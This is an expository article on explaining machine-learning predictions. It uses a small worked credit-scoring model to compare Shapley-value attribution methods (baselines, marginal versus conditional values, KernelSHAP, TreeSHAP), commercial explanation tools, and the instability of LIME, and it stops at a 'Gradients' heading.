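# Feature attribution, sparse models and knowledge graphs as ways to justify machine-learning predictions

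## What a justification of a prediction has to show

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from data. For example, a lender can fit a model to the records of past borrowers and use it to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default. Each input to the model, such as a missed payment, is a feature. The number the model outputs is the score, and what the lender does with it, such as refusing a loan if the score is above a threshold, is the decision.

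Some models are a short formula or a few rules, and a patient reader can follow them from input to output. A deep neural network passes its inputs through layers that contain thousands of fitted numbers in a modest network and billions in a large language model. Its developers can print out every number without learning why one applicant scored higher than another. Such a model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also uses the term for secret models, since a formula that a company refuses to disclose is just as opaque to the person it scores.

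Companies now sell tools for justifying predictions. These tools may produce a list of numbers, a smaller model or a chain of recorded facts, and users cannot answer the same question with all three.

### A credit model small enough to check by hand

Take a lender whose model reads three yes/no facts about an applicant: a recent missed payment (A), high card use (U) and a short credit history (H). Each letter stands for 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. The score is the chance of default in per cent:

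score = 5 + 6A + 4U + 8AU

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 10. The model receives H along with the other two facts, but the formula doesn't use it, so the eight possible kinds of applicant get only four different scores.

| Missed payment (A) | High card use (U) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5 | accept |
| yes | no | 11 | refuse |
| no | yes | 9 | accept |
| yes | yes | 23 | refuse |

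The applicant who wants an explanation has all three facts on her file. Her score is 5 + 6 + 4 + 8 = 23, and the lender refuses her.

The last term and the threshold cause most of the later problems with this model. The product AU equals 1 only when both facts hold, so its 8 points belong to the combination and to neither fact alone. Any method that gives each feature its own number still has to allocate those points somehow. Because of the threshold, scores of 11 and 23 both lead to refusal despite being very different estimates of risk, while scores of 9 and 11 lead to opposite decisions despite being nearly the same estimate. Explaining the score is therefore not enough to explain the refusal.

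Real credit models use far more than three features, but the toy model's whole formula is visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

### What "why" can mean

An applicant who asks why the model gave her a score of 23 may want to know how the model computed it, whether it is right, or what would have changed it. A good answer to one of these questions can fail to answer another.

The question of what a model computed is only about its formula. Rudin points out that an explanation in this sense describes how the model works, not how the world works. The two can differ greatly. *Explainable AI in Industry* (Lecue, Gade and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for practitioners, describes a network that predicted diseases from chest x-rays. The pixels that most influenced its predictions were on the radiologists' markings, not on the diseased tissue. A network like that can do well on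 marked images and fail on unmarked ones, and someone who checked only its accuracy on marked images would have no warning.

For a score of 23 per cent to be right, roughly 23 in every 100 applicants like this one should go on to default. The formula can't show whether they will, so the lender has to compare past scores with what borrowers then did. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that this is an argument from the model's overall track record. It works just as well for a model that no one understands, provided that the test data are plentiful and future cases resemble them (a large proviso, as Huang and Grote admit). A single borrower's outcome can't show whether the score was right, because 23 per cent could still have been a fair estimate for an applicant who repaid in full.

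Knowing how the model computed a score does not provide this evidence. In *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, Google Cloud tells users of its attribution tools that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality. A score can also be wrong because an input is false. If the bank filed somebody else's missed payment under the applicant's name, the model computed 23 correctly from that mistaken record.

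A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. The paper defines such an explanation as a statement that the model returned one score when certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can check this statement without seeing the model's internals.

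Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual of this kind describes only what a belief depends on, and that the belief need not reflect reality. Their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if that somebody had been born under a different sign, but this is no evidence for astrology. Similarly, a lender can truthfully tell an applicant which fact would have turned a refusal into an acceptance without establishing whether that fact has anything to do with repaying loans.

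The word "justification" is used for more than one of these questions. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reserves it for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached the decision. Huang and Grote use it to mean the case for deploying a model at all, across everyone it will score. In sales material it can mean almost any output that accompanies a prediction. It therefore helps to check which claim each product supports: that the model performed a given computation, that the result is right, or that a different input would have produced a different result.

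### Who asks, and about how much of the model

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the people who want explanations: developers debugging a model, business owners deciding whether to adopt it, staff who act on its output, regulators who audit it, and the people it affects. From interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications, Liao and colleagues collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. Some categories closely match the distinctions above. Users who ask "why" want the reason for a prediction, and users who ask "how to be that" want to know what to change to get a different one. Questions in other categories, about the training data and the model's performance, cannot be answered by inspecting the model.

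In the toy lender example, the developer would want to know whether the 8-point term reflects a real pattern or an accident in the records. An internal auditor would ask whether the scores are fair across groups of applicants. A customer support worker would need an explanation to answer a complaint. The applicant would want to know what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it, and in some countries the law requires the lender to give her reasons.

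These people also need explanations of different scope. A whole-model (or global) explanation describes how a model behaves across all inputs, as the table does for the toy model. A single-prediction (or local) explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's 23. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, assigns global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers with questions about credit decisions. Neither kind can replace the other. In the toy model, how much a missed payment matters depends on whether card use is high, so a general statement about missed payments may misdescribe a particular applicant.

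When engineers hand over a model, the explanation they provide fairly often leaves out what the recipients need to know. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The recipients then ask how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether they can trust the data sources, but the ranking doesn't show either.

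Who bears the burden of proof also depends on the question. Huang and Grote observe that developers and the institutions using a model have to show that it is reliable, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself. This is hard for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment. An explanation might direct her to the right line of the record, but only she knows that the line is false, and Huang and Grote think counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data.

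### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

If the lender tells the applicant in writing that her short credit history counted against her, that explanation of the model is false, because H has no effect on the score. She will probably believe it anyway, since her history is short and it is the sort of reason a loan officer would give.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for the letter's problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness, which some studies call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and it would still be unfaithful even if this lender's borrowers with short histories did default more often. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation misdescribes a model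 that reached the same conclusion in a different way.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where someone acts on the explanation. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, may be worst off when the explanation is convincing but false. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights supposedly important words in a text. It picks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed.

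They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect measures instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The toy example avoids this problem only because it is so simple.

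### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. An inherently interpretable model is small or simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. The toy formula qualifies, and so does a decision tree with a few branches. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) considers most explanation systems in the current machine-learning literature post-hoc to some degree. It says users must know which kind of explanation they have before relying on it to correct a fault or show compliance, because a post-hoc explanation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault.

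Rudin goes further and would drop post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. One common method is to fit a simple surrogate model to imitate a complex one. Rudin argues that if the surrogate always agreed with the original, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones. Even a surrogate that agrees closely can give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data that Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could match the predictions well using a rule about race that the original model does not contain. A credit surrogate could pick up short credit history in the same way, if the applicants with short histories were mostly the ones who had missed payments and run up their cards.

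This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against more modest statements. "With this one input changed, the score would have been 9" can be exactly true of a black box, and it isn't meant to replace the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any approximation loses information, but conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs instead of passing or failing it outright. They also hold that claims of interpretability "by design" need checking. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

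Liao and Varshney report that people often choose opaque models in practice because they perform better on a given dataset, take less human effort or are available off the shelf. They agree with Rudin, though, that a readable model can often perform as well on well-structured data with meaningful features.

### Three kinds of product

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share of a prediction. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring models, reports positive or negative numbers that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually close to the average prediction. One of its methods uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain.

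Sparse modelling builds a readable model from the start. *Introduction to Sparse Modeling* (Someda, 2019) describes the approach of Hacarus, a Kyoto company where Someda is a director, as using the fewest input features needed and setting as many of the other weights as possible to zero.

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each made of two entities and the relation between them. In *Is your AI triggering a second Copernican revolution?* (2026), Fujitsu offers to ground an AI system's answers in a graph of the customer's accumulated knowledge, so that the answers are more accurate and users have more reason to trust them.

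Fujitsu aptly calls this "presenting evidence", because a chain of recorded facts can support the claim that an answer is true without showing how the model arrived at it. Fiddler's feature attributions explain the model's output relative to a baseline, and they would be the same even if the missed payment on the applicant's file were someone else's. A lender can read the computation in a sparse model directly, but has to check borrowers' records to find out whether the model's scores are accurate.

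## Computing Shapley values for a prediction

The refused applicant scored 23, and an applicant with none of the three facts would have scored 5. A feature attribution has to divide the 18-point difference among A, U and H, including the 8 points that belong to A and U jointly. Amazon, Google and Fiddler all sell tools that can do this using a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in a 1953 paper on games with many players.

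Shapley values divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each is credited with the change in profit when they arrive. An employee's Shapley value is that credit averaged over every possible order of arrival. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features take the place of the employees and the model's score takes the place of the profit.

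### The rule applied to the refused applicant

We start with the applicant who has none of the facts and switch them on one at a time. If A comes before U, A raises the score from 5 to 11, a gain of 6, and U then raises it from 11 to 23, a gain of 12. If U comes first, it adds 4 and A then adds 14. H adds nothing in any position. A comes before U in three of the six possible orders, so A's average is (6 + 14) / 2 = 10 and U's is (12 + 4) / 2 = 8. H's value is 0, so the three values sum to 18, which is 23 minus 5.

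The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before the one in question. Let n be the number of features, S any set of them that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the score when only the features in S are switched on. Then:

Shapley value of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. For A there are four such sets: the empty set, U alone, H alone, and U with H. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and A adds 6, 14, 6 and 14 points to them, so the weighted average is again 10.

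Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies the four axioms listed in *The Explanation Game* (2019). The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). A player who never changes the total gets nothing (dummy). Two players who always contribute the same amount get equal shares (symmetry). If a game is the sum of two other games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two games (linearity).

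For the toy model, the axioms give the Shapley values without averaging over orders. Linearity lets us divide the terms 6A, 4U and 8AU separately. Only A affects the first term, so A gets all 6 points, and U likewise gets all 4 points of the second. A and U are interchangeable in the third term, so each gets 4 of its 8 points. The totals are 10 for A and 8 for U. The even split of the last 8 points comes entirely from the symmetry axiom, since the lender's records contain no evidence for it.

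### From game theory to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the rule popular in machine learning under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They credit three earlier machine-learning methods that used it. One retrained the model on every subset of the features, and the other two kept the trained model and estimated its output with some features removed.

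Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. They argued that, among methods of this form, only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the numbers add up to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) corrects this argument by showing that a method that always adds the features in one fixed order also has all three properties. On the toy model, adding A first every time gives A 6 points and U 12. The symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant, is needed to rule out such methods.

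Restoring the axiom easily closes that gap. Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a more serious problem. The uniqueness theorem applies only once the game v is fixed, and a prediction doesn't come with a single such game. A company can open with some employees missing, but a credit model needs a value for every feature each time it runs. We therefore have to choose what to enter for the missing features, and each choice defines a different game with its own Shapley values.

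### Choosing the baseline

The simplest choice is to take the missing values from one reference input, the baseline. The calculation above used an applicant with none of the facts. Suppose the lender instead uses an approved applicant with high card use, no missed payment and a score of 9. Both applicants have U, so switching it on changes nothing. U now gets 0, and A gets 14, the whole difference between the two scores.

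Both attributions are correct. The first explains why her score of 23 is higher than the 5 that someone with a clean file gets, and the second explains why it is higher than this approved applicant's 9. Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells its customers that explanations are typically contrastive, so the same prediction can have different explanations against different baselines, and it calls the choice of baseline "crucial".

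Sundararajan and Najmi see some value in this freedom. If an applicant cannot change her age, the lender can pick a baseline of the same age, and the attribution then falls only on things she can change. The toy applicant can't undo a missed payment. If the baseline also has a missed payment but has low card use, it scores 11, and U gets 12 and A gets 0. That may be more useful to her than the other two attributions, but it could also make the missed payment look harmless.

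A baseline that looks neutral can still make attributions depend on how the data are coded. Chen and Covert's survey describes a linear model that predicts from height, weight and gender, and explains it against a baseline of all zeros. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If they code male as 1, in an otherwise equivalent model, it gets −10. Using each feature's average as the baseline removes this dependence in a linear model, but the average of a yes/no feature, such as whether an applicant missed a payment, is a fraction that describes no real applicant.

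### Filling in missing features from other applicants

A tool can compare the score with the average over many applicants instead of with a single reference applicant. This requires some information about the population. Suppose half of all applicants have A, regardless of their other facts, half have U, and U and H always occur together. Then the four kinds of applicant are equally common, with scores of 5, 11, 9 and 23, and the average is 12. The attribution has to divide the 11-point difference between the applicant's score of 23 and this average among the applicant's facts.

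One method holds the known features at the applicant's values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen applicants, ignoring correlations between features. If only A is known, half of the fill-ins have high card use, and the expected score is the average of 11 and 23, or 17. If only U is known, it is the average of 9 and 23, or 16. So A adds 5 points when it comes first (12 to 17) and 7 when it comes after U (16 to 23), which averages to 6. U adds 4 or 6, which averages to 5, and H adds nothing. Averaging the single-baseline attributions over the four kinds of applicant gives the same answer. For A, those attributions are 10, 14, 0 and 0, which average to 6.

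The alternative is to fill in the missing features only from applicants who share the known facts. If H is the only known fact, every matching applicant also has high card use, so the expected score rises from 12 to 16 even though the model doesn't use H. Learning U after H then adds nothing, because H already implies high card use. Averaged over the six orders, U and H get 2.33 each and A gets 6.33. A's value rises, even though A is independent of the other two, because high card use is now known before A in two thirds of the orders instead of half, and A is then worth 7 points instead of 5.

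| Comparison for the score of 23 | Starting score | A | U | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the facts | 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Approved applicant with high card use | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused applicant with a missed payment and low card use | 11 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| All applicants, ignoring correlation | 12 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| All applicants, matching the known facts | 12 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

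Researchers call the results of the first method marginal or interventional Shapley values, and those of the second conditional or observational Shapley values. The two methods give the same values if the features are all independent of one another, which is rare in credit data.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional method. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they suggested assuming the features are independent, which turns the calculation into the marginal one. Other researchers then worked on better approximations of the conditional values.

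Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that these improvements were a mistake because the supposed approximation was already the right definition. They distinguish the applicant's actual circumstances from the values entered into the program. Her card use and credit history may well be connected in life, but changing the entry for one doesn't change the entry for the other. To find out how the program uses U, one should therefore set U and keep the usual distribution of the remaining entries. This requires no theory of how borrowers behave. Their example is a model that outputs its first feature and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal. The conditional method gives both features equal credit, while the marginal method gives the second one zero.

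The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the game v, not to the model. In the conditional game H does make a difference, since knowing it moves the expected score from 12 to 16. Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi both draw this distinction, and both want a feature that the model ignores to get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in a fairness audit, conditional values could lead the auditor to conclude that a model uses a forbidden characteristic when it doesn't.

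They also show that conditional values can be fragile when a tool estimates them directly from the training data. On records of 442 diabetes patients, they fitted a linear model that used three of the ten available features, and the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten attributions became identical, because no two patients shared an exact value for any feature. Whichever feature came first therefore identified the patient and received all the credit, and each feature came first equally often.

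Supporters of the conditional method object that the marginal method creates unrealistic inputs. In the toy population, nobody has high card use without a short history, yet the marginal calculation includes scores for such people. This is harmless with the toy formula, but a complex model's output for them may be meaningless because its training data included nobody like them. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such unrealistic inputs can also produce misleading attributions when a tool uses a single baseline.

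The credit that conditional values give to features the model does not use can also be informative. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model did use. An auditor might want this when a lender has removed a protected characteristic from a model but kept proxies for it. Chen and colleagues add that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations, can also find proxies.

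They conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they ran an experiment for each side. For the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, the marginal value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output (in log odds) changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment does confirm that conditional rankings put some features near the top that can't change the score.

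In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they shared credit with the dropped genes. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

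*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in the missing features, using knowledge of what causes what. If new borrowers get low credit limits and so use up most of them, short history is a cause of high card use, and the causal method gives H its 2.33 points. If something else causes both, H gets 0, even though the model and the data are the same. In their survey, Chen and Covert judge such methods impractical for most purposes, since nobody knows the causal structure in the vast majority of applications.

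Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard and leaves the marginal one aside. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a paper on predicting students' performance, says there is no single correct way to treat the features left out. Still, a lender who has to explain how its model scored an applicant has good reason to use marginal values. With conditional values, the lender would tell the applicant that her short history lowered her score by 2.33 points, even though her score would still have been 23 with a longer history and everything else the same.

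### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the value of v for every subset of the features. Each feature can be in or out, so three features have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million and 50 have about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million model runs per second, 50 features would take about 36 years. Filling in the missing values from 100 other applicants instead of one baseline would take 100 times as long.

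KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression and works with any model. The tool switches on various subsets of features, runs the model on each, and fits the additive formula that best reproduces the results. Each subset of size |S| counts in the fit with the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of that size) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

so the smallest and largest subsets count most. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the baseline score and the applicant's score exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values.

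On the toy model with the all-clear baseline, the best fit is 5 + 10A + 8U. Its coefficients are the exact Shapley values, 10 and 8, but it approximates the model poorly. It gives 15 for an applicant with only a missed payment, whom the model scores at 11, and 13 for one with only high card use, whom the model scores at 9. A user therefore shouldn't read the coefficients as predictions of how the score would change if one fact changed.

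Running the model on a sample of the subsets instead of all of them saves computation but introduces sampling error. Two estimates for the same applicant can differ slightly, and the error shrinks only as the number of model runs grows. Chen and Covert's survey compared several sampling methods on models with 10, 79 and 280 features. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its complement reached accurate values fastest on the two smaller models. On the largest, it was slower than methods that use more of their runs on the features whose contributions vary most. KernelSHAP in its usual form also computes marginal values, which involve invented inputs.

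Computing conditional values for an arbitrary model is harder because the tool must first estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones. If the known feature is a height of 5.879 feet, an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, the data may include no one else of that height. Researchers have tried assuming a bell-shaped distribution, matching on similar values and training a second model to fill in the missing features. Chen and colleagues note that these estimates can't be checked against a known right answer except in simple artificial cases.

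### TreeSHAP

Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree takes an applicant through a series of questions to an end point, or leaf, that holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Whether an applicant reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. A leaf four questions deep involves at most four features, even if the model uses 200.

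TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid listing every feature subset. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of all subsets that would flow into each leaf. The linearity axiom lets it add up the results for the separate trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. The algorithm doesn't use sampling, so two runs give the same answer.

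This works only for trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP has two definitions of v. The interventional version fills in missing features from a set of background applicants and computes exact marginal values for that set. Its running time increases with the size of the set. The path-dependent version needs no background set. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went down it.

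In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues class path-dependent TreeSHAP as a biased estimate of conditional values. If the toy model's formula is written as a tree that splits on A and then U, the algorithm gives H zero because the tree never splits on H. The attribution is 6, 5 and 0, which matches the marginal values, while the correct conditional values are 6.33, 2.33 and 2.33. Adding a redundant split on H at the top, with the same splits on A and U below it on both sides, leaves the scores of all eight possible applicants unchanged. But the split on H now divides the training examples before they reach the split on U, and the algorithm returns the correct conditional values.

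A learning algorithm would gain nothing by adding that extra split, but attributions also depend on layout in more natural trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that use the same two features and make identical predictions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other. A lender that retrained its model could therefore see the reported reasons change while every score stayed the same.

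Users of the shap package, which Lundberg started, may be running this version through XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), when someone requests path-dependent values for an XGBoost model, shap passes the job to XGBoost's own code and returns the result.

### What commercial tools compute

AWS's SageMaker Clarify service computes attributions with an optimised form of KernelSHAP. According to AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*, customers specify settings including at least one row of baseline data and a number of samples. The tool sets missing features to their baseline values, so the results are single-baseline or marginal values, not conditional ones. In the toy example, it would give H no credit, apart from sampling error.

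A passage in AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* could mislead readers. It presents the method as a way to account for features that depend on each other, and says that training a separate model for each combination of 50 features would be impractical. Considering every combination does stop two correlated features from hiding each other's effect, but the tool can still enter combinations of values that no applicant has. KernelSHAP also runs the existing model on altered inputs rather than training a new model for each combination.

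AWS's *Model Explainability* says that Clarify no longer accepts new customers and that AWS plans no new features, although existing customers can keep using it.

Google's Vertex Explainable AI uses Sampled Shapley for tabular models. It adds the features in a sample of the possible orders and averages their contributions. The customer can choose from 1 to 50 orders, and Google Cloud suggests 25 to those who are unsure. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders. For the toy applicant, A contributes 6 or 14 depending on the order, so 25 random orders would typically put its value within about a point of the correct 10. The error could be much larger in a model with more interactions, and Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions could change dramatically when a customer increases the number of orders.

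Fiddler AI lets customers choose among standard SHAP, its own variant of SHAP, a gradient-based method, and methods that permute features or replace them with baseline values. To interpret an attribution from Fiddler, readers therefore need to know which method produced it.

Using more orders won't correct a badly chosen baseline. If a Vertex customer doesn't supply a baseline, the tool sets every feature to zero. In the toy model as written, this baseline is the applicant with none of the facts, and the attribution is 10 for A and 8 for U. Suppose the lender's database had instead recorded the first fact as "no recent missed payment", with 1 for a clean record. The default baseline would then be an applicant with a missed payment, who scores 11. For the same model and refused applicant, the attribution would be 0 for the missed payment and 12 for card use.

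## Attributing a prediction by local approximation and by gradients

A Shapley value compares the applicant's file with a baseline that may be very different from it. LIME and gradient methods start from the model's behavior near her file. LIME fits a short formula to the model's scores for altered copies of the file, and a gradient measures how fast the score changes as one input changes.

### How LIME works

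Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complex model may follow a curve that no short formula matches everywhere, but a straight line can match a small enough piece of it. LIME fits that line in five steps:

1. Describe the input as parts that a person can recognise, each present or absent. These are facts for the applicant, words for a text and patches of similar pixels (super-pixels) for a photograph.
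2. Make altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Pick a limited number of parts and fit the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. Its slopes are the explanation.

For tables of numbers, the tool usually draws new values for each column from a bell curve and treats the columns as independent. Like many Shapley tools, it can therefore generate combinations of values that no real person has.

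In the toy credit model, H never changes the score, so its slope is zero when the tool scores all eight combinations of facts. That leaves the four combinations of A and U, which score 5 with neither fact, 11 with A alone, 9 with U alone and 23 with both. If all four count equally, each fact's slope is the average of its effect with and without the other fact. The slopes are 10 for A and 8 for U, the same as their Shapley values against a clean file, and the best formula is 3 + 10A + 8U. It gives the applicant 21 instead of the model's 23, because a formula with no AU term can't match all four scores.

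Now suppose closer cases count for more. The two applicants who differ from her by one fact then count for more than the one with neither fact, who differs by two. The formula passes exactly through her score and her two neighbours' scores in the narrowest neighbourhood, so A's slope is 23 − 9 = 14 and U's is 23 − 11 = 12. In the table, D² is the number of facts changed.

| Neighbourhood | Slope of A | Slope of U | Fitted score for her (model: 23) | Fitted score with neither fact (model: 5) |
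|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases count equally | 10 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| σ = 1 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 23.0 | −2.7 |
| Narrowest (limit) | 14 | 12 | 23 | −3 |

Every row is a correct LIME explanation of the same prediction. Someone who sees only the slopes can't tell which width produced them. The explanations with narrow widths approximate the model well for applicants similar to her, but they would predict a negative probability of default for an applicant with a clean file.

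In this example the width changes only the size of the slopes, but in other cases it can change their sign. Suppose that having both facts took 8 points off the score instead of adding 8. The four scores would be 5, 11, 9 and 7. LIME would then give A a slope of +2 with equal weights, zero at a width of about 0.95, and −2 in the narrowest neighbourhood. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing these settings can easily reverse an explanation, and says there is no effective way to find the best ones. *Green LIME* (2025) says researchers are still discussing how to choose the width.

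Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how closely the formula matches the model on the sampled inputs. That would show the 2-point errors of the equal-weight fit, but not whether the neighbourhood was sensible, since the narrow fit is almost perfect on the cases it counts.

### Why repeated runs disagree

A photograph split into 20 patches has about a million combinations, so LIME uses a random sample of them, which differs from run to run. Different samples can produce conflicting explanations, as a deliberately tiny example shows. Suppose a run scores the applicant and three altered copies, which have only A, only U and only H. The formula that fits all four scores is 1 + 10A + 8U + 4H. In the next run the copies have A and H, U and H, and no facts at all, and the formula that fits all four scores is 5 + 14A + 12U − 8H. Her short credit history, which doesn't affect the model's score,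 counts against her in one explanation and in her favour in the other.

Real tools take thousands of samples. Later tests found that explanations can still change with the random seed, although Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained one image twice with 16,384 samples each time and changed only the seed. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

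They trace the problem to the weights. LIME's default width for images is 0.25. With 20 patches, a copy that lacks half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that lacks a single patch gets about 10⁻⁷. Copies with at most one patch missing turn up about twice in 100,000 draws, so 16,384 random copies would include fewer than one on average. The sample therefore has almost no influence on the fit, and a penalty that favours small slopes pulls the explanation towards zero. Tan and colleagues draw the copies near the original instead of drawing them everywhere and discounting most of them, which leads to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples.

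The problem also occurs with loan data. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) used 56,311 loan records from Italian financial institutions and an ensemble of decision trees with 20 features. They ran LIME ten times on the same customer. One choice of width and penalty gave consistent explanations, and the main reasons (a good credit-bureau score, no months with unpaid instalments) made financial sense. When they changed those settings, the explanation differed on every run. CRIF, a credit-information company that employs several of the researchers, helped fund the work.

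Visani and colleagues propose checking whether repeated runs pick the same features and whether each feature's slopes agree within their margins of error, which any lender could do. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average rank correlation between the explanations from every pair of runs. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable only by reusing the same sample, so H would get the same wrong number every time.

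A stable explanation can also be inaccurate, as Visani and colleagues admit. A wide neighbourhood can give stable slopes that poorly describe how the model behaves near the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, therefore looks for the most stable setting that still fits the model locally. LIME can still fail. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. Only one pair matters for any one person, and they found that LIME struggled to identify it.

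### Gradients

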